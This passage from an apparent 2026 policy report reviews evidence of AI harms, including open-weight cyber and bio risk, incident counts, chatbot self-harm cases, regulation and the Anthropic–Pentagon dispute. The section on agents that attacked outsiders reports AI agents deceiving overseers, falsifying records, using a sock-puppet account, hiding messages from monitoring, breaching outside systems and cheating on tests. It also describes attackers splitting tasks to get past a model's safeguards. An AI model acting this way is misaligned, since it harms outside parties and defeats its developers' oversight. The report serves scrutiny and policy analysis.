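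It was probably even smaller than the scores suggest, because the team did not give rival open models the same extra training. The absolute level of danger is less certain because the team used simple tools and small training sets, and most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. OpenAI also had an interest in a reassuring answer, although it published the design and involved outsiders.

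The study's age is a bigger problem. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its hosted system ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. A year later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Open models may therefore have passed the level of capability at which OpenAI began taking extra precautions.

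That is an inference from general ability, and CAISI's biology test cannot confirm it. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate. Repeating OpenAI's worst-case study on current open models would provide better evidence than more refusal tests.

### Cyberattacks

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk low, partly because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In making this judgement, they explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

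The models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss for hacking on 264 practice challenges, but in a 2025 test it could not break through any of five simulated networks unless it received hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking itself.

A year later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two newer open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for specialists with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

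The other kind of test is a simulated company network, which a model must attack from start to finish. The main network has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. A model may also get stuck because it plans poorly over long periods rather than because it doesn't know how to hack.

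In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on the same network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no one defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations, and only once an attacker has access.

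Another finding from October 2026 is closer to real crime. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before the update reaches users, so anyone can study a flaw while most people still have it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to develop. Skilled people could already do this, so the model mainly makes it faster and cheaper. Browser makers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and releasing the update, which makes this one of the easier risks to reduce.

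These laboratory results show what a criminal could do with an open model, but there is no comparable count of what criminals have done. Downloaded models are hard to observe, so the lack of a count is weak evidence of safety.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed models were as capable as today's best open ones. Estimates vary with the subject and the method.

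| Estimate | Published | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | General capability | Less than a year |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
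| AISI | July 2026 | Two open models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The first and second estimates both use Epoch AI's data, so the method of calculation evidently matters a great deal. The trend is unclear too. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's latest figure is near the top of AISI's new range. One possible reason is that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026. AISI warned at the time that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would match that jump.

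A gap of a few months can still be a large difference in ability. The four-month gap that Epoch AI measured in May is about as large on its index as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The first half of The Next Web's headline, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, therefore goes too far. The second half is fairer, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests but never refused to help develop an attack when the request did not sound malicious.

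A short gap between hosted and open models limits what safeguards on hosted models can achieve, because those safeguards mostly delay misuse. Suppose a hosted model gains the ability in January to find a certain kind of software flaw, and its developer prevents criminals from using it. If the gap is five months, they can download an open model with a similar ability in June. A hospital that updates its systems every autumn would then be exposed all summer. With a two-year gap, it would have updated twice before the open model appeared. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

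Any single developer also has less reason to hold back a model if a comparable open one will appear within months anyway, because holding it back prevents little harm. Every developer can make this argument, so the risk can climb even though no single release seems to add much. If each new model makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the last, ten releases make it about 63% more likely. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this, and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

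### The case for openness

Open weights allow research that hosted models do not. Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and AISI has a team that depends on them. Open models also let outsiders check a developer's claims, and they make results easier to repeat, because a company can retire a hosted model while others are still studying it. But some research, such as tracing where a model's prejudices come from, also requires the training data, which developers seldom release.

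For users, the main advantages are privacy, control and price. Sensitive records can stay on the user's own computers, as in the clinic, and no supplier can change the model without warning. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt one to their needs. Competition between hosting services also pushes prices down. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. (Cheap computing helps attackers as well, of course.)

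A more political argument for open models is that they spread power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may say and do, and that decision affects more of public life as more people rely on such models for information. With open weights, many organisations can decide this for themselves. Open weights also reduce the danger that thousands of products fail together because they all depend on one company's model, unless those products all use the same open model instead. Openness does little to reduce concentration among chipmakers, as Kapoor and colleagues admit.

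People who think the benefits of open release outweigh the risks can point out that nearly all users are honest, that defenders gain the same tools as attackers, and that nobody can withdraw models already released. New restrictions would therefore have immediate drawbacks and leave much of the present risk in place. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

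The case for open release is weaker for the most capable models. A clinic using a model to tidy up its notes does not need the newest one, and much research on how models work can use last year's models. The added danger comes mainly from new abilities at the frontier, with the important exception of abuse imagery. This favours delaying only the few releases that bring a dangerous new ability. Delay also has drawbacks, because competitors and security teams want the newest models and an American delay would not bind Chinese companies.

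The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, which favours openness, proposes a compromise. Leading American companies would receive legal protection from competition law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly release capable open-weight models, each after an independent risk evaluation. The think tank concedes that few models may be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release.

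### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models under free and open-source licences from preparing technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to businesses that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are open.

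Some of these duties make little sense after an open release. A developer can't report incidents it never hears about, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) traces the gaps in the Act to this loss of control, and recommends controls on specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. The EU also treats a business that significantly changes a model's capabilities as a provider with its own duties. This should work for software companies, but criminals who modify a model are unlikely to register.

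American policy has moved from studying open models to promoting them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to report on their risks and benefits. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024 and essentially adopted the marginal-risk approach as policy. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

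In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The details followed on August 4. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reports that developers would voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing. American open-weight models are exempt, although the government may review them later if their abilities jump. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

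Exempting open models from testing before release is defensible while American open models remain well behind closed ones, because weaker models need less scrutiny. As a general principle, though, the exemption is backwards, because a company can correct or withdraw a closed model after release but can't do the same for an open one. A threshold based on capability alone would exempt weak open models while still requiring tests of strong ones.

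The administration has kept this policy. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* quotes a White House official who affirmed "strong support" for open-weight models on November 24, while the government considers tougher action against Chinese ones. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft and Palantir signed the letter, but Anthropic, headed by Dario Amodei, refused. Both executives' positions suit their companies' business. Amodei argues that sufficiently capable models could help people turn publicly available information into biological weapons. If he is right, removing dangerous material from a model's training data would protect less than its supporters hope.

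### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The most detailed guidance written specifically for capable open-weight models comes from China. Tse and colleagues published the framework in November 2026. It is voluntary, and staff at Z.AI, which develops the GLM models it would cover, helped write it. But it treats an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because a developer loses control of an open model after release. It also requires developers to judge the model by what a well-resourced attacker could modify it to do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

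Developers are to consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do after people modify it, and how well society can absorb the harm. A model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society but too dangerous in a less prepared one. This approach is sensible in theory but hard to apply, because weights released for a well-prepared country are available in unprepared ones the same day.

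The result puts a model into one of three zones. Green models may be released in full, yellow ones only in stages or to approved users, and red ones may not be released before a new evaluation. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.AI's servers, and the weights followed after the safety evaluations. Staging gave defenders a head start but did not remove the model's ability to attack software, and GLM-5.3 later produced the Firefox attacks for Epoch AI.

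The framework leaves loss of control and systemic risks out of its list. Tse and colleagues say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does, and they promise to add them if such evidence appears. The omission follows from the idea of marginal risk, because a danger that is equally great with open and closed weights is not an argument against openness. However, the wider framework they build on does set limits for loss of control, and they adopt those limits.

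Openness could still plausibly affect risk. A company that finds its hosted model evading oversight can shut it down everywhere, but it cannot do that with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that flaws in an open model, including an ability to trick monitoring, can spread to every product built on it. But outside researchers who can inspect the weights may discover such a flaw sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A first step would be to find flaws that occur in both open and hosted models, and compare how long they took to discover in each and how many users were still running the faulty version a year later.

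## What is known about harm from commercial AI

There is more evidence of harm from commercial AI than from open-weight models or secret targeting software, as one would expect, since companies can monitor the models they host. But the companies hold much of this evidence, and some of the most quoted figures are counts of news stories.

Commercial harm takes several forms, and each needs its own evidence. A product can hurt its users or bystanders, and a customer can misuse a hosted model to hurt someone else. A company's own system can attack outsiders during testing before release. A few successful companies may also gain too much power over everyone else.

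### What incident databases count

MUFG, a Japanese bank, reports in a set of slides that AI incidents rose tenfold, from roughly 50 a month in 2020 to nearly 500 in early 2026. It credits Stanford University's AI Index 2026 and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. MUFG's own chart shows a smaller rise, about ninefold based on a monthly total of 435 or about sixfold based on a six-month average of 326.

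OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* finds events through a news service that scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor classes an event as an incident if AI has caused harm, and as a hazard if AI plausibly could cause harm. Of 17 consecutive entries from December 1 and 2, 2026, nine are hazards, including Elon Musk warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister telling students about deepfakes. The other eight are incidents, each of which adds one to the total. They include a breach of Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents and a fake picture that started dating rumours about two South Korean actors.

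The entries' dates also follow news coverage. One entry dated December 2 covers Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose pirated books it had used for training, but the company had agreed to the settlement more than a year earlier. The entry mentions a Croatian novelist, so it probably came from a new article about the old case.

Part of any rise in reported incidents may come from extra press coverage. The OECD put its monitor's total at about 19,011 when the latest entry was from November 12, and the total had grown by more than 550 about three weeks later. Yet the OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some is growing while coverage of others is shrinking. Counts also depend on the method used,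 as the AI Incident Database has 362 entries for all of 2025, about as many as the OECD's monitor was finding each month by early 2026.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not give the rate of harm, which also depends on how much people use AI. Few people used chatbots in 2020, but by mid-2026 more than a billion people talked to one every week, according to the United Nations panel. If incidents rose tenfold while use rose a hundredfold, each use would be ten times safer on average, even though total harm had grown. Regulators need the total to decide how many inspectors to hire, and the rate to judge whether products are getting safer. TIME reports that Mylius, whose team mapped AI governance documents, is working with the AI Incident Database on methods from disease surveillance to separate real trends from noise in the press. That should improve the incident counts, but calculating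 a rate will also require data on use.

### Driverless cars

Injury crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis can be measured against the distance they drive. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, so Waymo can't easily leave out the bad ones.

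Waymo made this comparison itself, and human crash rates are harder to measure because people don't report every minor crash to the police. The comparison applies only to the places where Waymo operates. An injury rate also leaves out failures that hurt nobody, such as the cars that drove into a closed construction zone and led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles, which is too few to reliably show a difference in deaths.

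Still, these problems don't easily explain an 82% reduction. Another weakness of incident databases is that they would list every Waymo crash but not the crashes that Waymo cars avoided.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The evidence on chatbots consists mostly of individual cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit alleges that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never intervened. OpenAI replied that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that it had suggested he seek help more than 100 times. In an earlier case, the mother of a 14-year-old in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. The company and Google agreed to settle in January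 2026, which leaves causation unresolved.

The UN panel links several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to reinforce whatever its user already believes. That mechanism is plausible, and the conversation logs in some of these cases are disturbing, so it is reasonable to conclude that chatbots have contributed to some deaths. Nobody knows how many deaths they have contributed to, or how many people they have talked out of suicide.

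OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is the closest thing to a published rate of harm, but it measures distress rather than harm from the product. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with that many users would have many such conversations.

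A better study would compare similar users before and after a change in the model. One suitable occasion was in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. For such a comparison, outside researchers would need health records and the company's logs.

### Misuse of hosted models

AI developers regularly report on customers they have caught misusing their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 targets, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of those intrusions succeeded. The attackers had broken the job into innocent-looking pieces and told the model that it was helping a security firm test defences. Anthropic banned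 the accounts and warned the victims.

These reports are good evidence that the misuse happens, but they don't reliably show how much there is, because they cover only customers who got caught. A company that searches harder will therefore look worse. Outsiders rarely see enough to check the details, and reporting a foiled attack also lets a company advertise its model's power and its own vigilance.

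A company that hosts its own models can still fail to notice misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a statement by Dario Amodei that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, and that its filters are strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter that it had not noticed at the time. The gap led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

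Companies that host AI models can restrict how they are used, but sometimes fail to do so. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated these numbers from a sample of 20,000 images. xAI restricted the feature within weeks, after several governments protested, but the images were already in circulation. New Mexico has since sued xAI, alleging that it ignored repeated warnings.

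Many attacks can't be traced to either a hosted or an open-weight model. In December 2026 Microsoft reported that attackers had used an AI framework called CyberStrikeAI to breach an internet provider's servers within minutes. The OECD's entry on the attack does not identify the model behind it. Victims usually can't supply that detail, which is necessary for judging which form of release is more dangerous.

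### Agents that attacked outsiders

The third kind of harm involves no malicious customer. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had left internet access on so agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

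In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project unrelated to the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a chance keyword match led the agent to the software's developers. It planned for an automatic update to carry the code into the simulated network, and hid the code behind a genuine bug fix. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for its own work. After 34 hours it had achieved nothing, because the maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

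Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The Hacker News points out that these are counts, not rates. Comparing the share of runs affected is fairer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21%, while AISI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol imply one out of 35, or 3%. These percentages still don't establish which model is safer, because a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, and AISI has not shown that both models encountered this fault equally often.

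The agent may have treated everything it met as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the situation in simulation. The model's reasoning often described the targets as simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that telling the model that the target was real and uninvolved did not lower the rate of attacks. So confusion about what was real was probably not the main cause.

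When Anthropic replayed the test from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). Newer models are not always safer. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

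OpenAI's incident went further because its agents got into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May, when agents without permission to communicate began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages. They also used this server to reach the internet. After heavy agent traffic crashed the server, OpenAI rebuilt it in July, and the agents set up a new message board. Within days they had found leaked passwords for Hugging Face and exploited previously unknown flaws. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Meanwhile, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

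The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they had misread how OpenAI would grade it. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. People at OpenAI made mistakes too, as one team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about it.

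At Anthropic, a contractor's configuration error connected models to the open internet after they had been told they were offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models then entered real companies' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases, or one in 47,000. After a fourth case turned up, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, for a rate of one in 120 million. The lower rate is not evidence of lower risk, because most of the added transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a useful rate would count only situations in which the harm could have happened.

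| Tests | Internet access | What happened to outsiders | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Agents took some private data from Hugging Face | A security alert, about ten weeks after the first message |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Models entered real companies' systems in four cases | Searches of old transcripts |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Attacks failed, with no known harm | Unusual network traffic |

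The damage so far is small, and all of these models ran with weaker safeguards than the versions customers use. That should reassure customers more than it reassures third parties. Developers have to test their strongest models without safeguards to learn what those models can do, so third parties will face this risk again with each new model. *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic admits in a securities filing that its monitoring does not cover every internal or external use of its models.

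### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies also have to assess harm that has not yet happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting against their developer's intentions. Anthropic's reasons are that the models probably can't do much in secret, their known misalignment is mild, severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and monitoring would probably stop most of what remained. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

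The most informative outside check came in October from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on their view that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on confidence in the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

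If the risk from an AI system is low only because its abilities are limited, the risk will not stay low if those abilities keep growing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

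METR's independence is open to question. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has social ties to AI companies' staff, shares a building with some of them and has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give. Gyges is right that METR can't compel anything. But METR's findings still deserve weight, because a captured reviewer would hardly have called Anthropic's central safety argument far from adequate.

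### Concentration of power

Commercial success can be a risk if it gives a few companies too much influence. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel warns that this concentration could undermine democratic accountability or help an authoritarian government take control.

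How this leads to harm is much less documented. One route is politics. In 2025, investors and an OpenAI co-founder helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who want strict AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Another route is dependence, since most countries cannot build or inspect the models their schools and hospitals use. The same few companies also sell to armed forces. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whose objectives an "aligned" model serves, because the interests of AI's leaders differ from those of workers and of people in poor countries.

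Measures against misuse can make the concentration worse. For months, Anthropic offered its most capable hacking models only to selected partners, so that they could repair their software first. That was probably wise, but it let one company choose who got protection early. In June the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifted them, as Kumari reports, which gave officials some of that choice. Experts can rate how serious they think this danger is, but there are no incidents to count and no agreed measure of the harm.

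### Do companies have reason to be careful?

Companies that release first win customers, revenue and investment, while others bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose early release would earn a company $500 million but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the gain. But if the company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, it expects to pay only $200 million. Releasing is then profitable, so even a careful company might release too early. Competition adds pressure, because a rival may take the $500 million if the company waits.

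Competition may also affect how models behave. Acemoglu argues that companies train their models to score well on user approval, engagement and task completion, and that this produces flattery, overconfidence and cheating. The argument fits both the flattering chatbots and OpenAI's agents, which kept working on impossible tasks. But commercial pressure may not have been the cause, since a university that trained a model on the same measures might get the same behaviour.

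The reply is that companies already face checks on harm, because victims can sue, customers can leave, and the host of a model can detect abuse early and correct it. Amodei offers Anthropic's record as evidence. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, and Amodei thinks it lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot in many such choices, but suspects that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

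Insiders disagree about how well these restraints work. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026). Robinson worries mostly about ordinary carelessness rather than human extinction.

Lawsuits and reputation probably restrain companies fairly well when the harm is visible, has an identifiable victim and is small enough to pay for. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian meets all three conditions, but a chatbot that worsens someone's illness meets them only partly, because causation is hard to prove. Lawsuits and reputation work worst for disasters larger than the company's assets and for gradual harms such as political influence, where no single victim has a case. The argument that commercial incentives lead companies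 to cause harm is therefore strongest for the risks with the least evidence from past incidents.

### Rules for developers

The EU has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict the models or withdraw them from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

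American states have relied more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for companies that sign computing deals worth hundreds of billions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of such state laws.

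Unlike many rules, SB 53 covers some risks from a company's internal use of its models. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The duty to report incidents is narrower, because most of the listed incidents require death, injury or a catastrophe. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be reportable only if it counted as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company's lawyers could easily argue that it did not.

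Before these laws, safety depended mainly on voluntary frameworks, in which companies state which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The third version, from 2026, dropped that unilateral promise, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, but the incentive argument also predicts it, since a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. California's law gives such frameworks some force by letting the state fine a company that breaks its own, but the company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

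## Commercial and open-weight models in military use

AI companies also write rules for their military customers, and in 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept Anthropic's. The dispute concerned a version of a product that anyone can buy. Meta's Llama models reached armed forces as free downloads. Both companies' models passed through more than one of the three categories (military, open-source and private-sector AI), and different people could restrict their use at each step.

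### How Claude reached the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and supplies through partners' platforms. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The most detailed public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements.

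Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Once a copy of Claude runs on a military network, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

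Claude is normally hosted, but a copy on a classified network is more like an open-weight model with one authorised user. Anthropic still decides how to train each version and whether to supply the next.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services.

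Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, for different reasons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. The objection to mass surveillance was mostly about the law. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

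Pentagon officials thought Anthropic, a supplier, was claiming a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it. But the worry about having to call for permission is reasonable, because a commander planning an operation can't rely on permission that may not come.

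Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He warned that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

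The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still on military systems. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Michael was still sending Amodei contract language and wrote "we are very close here", but they never reached an agreement.

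### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The California case concerned section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition, that the government had denied it a fair process, and that the ban was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

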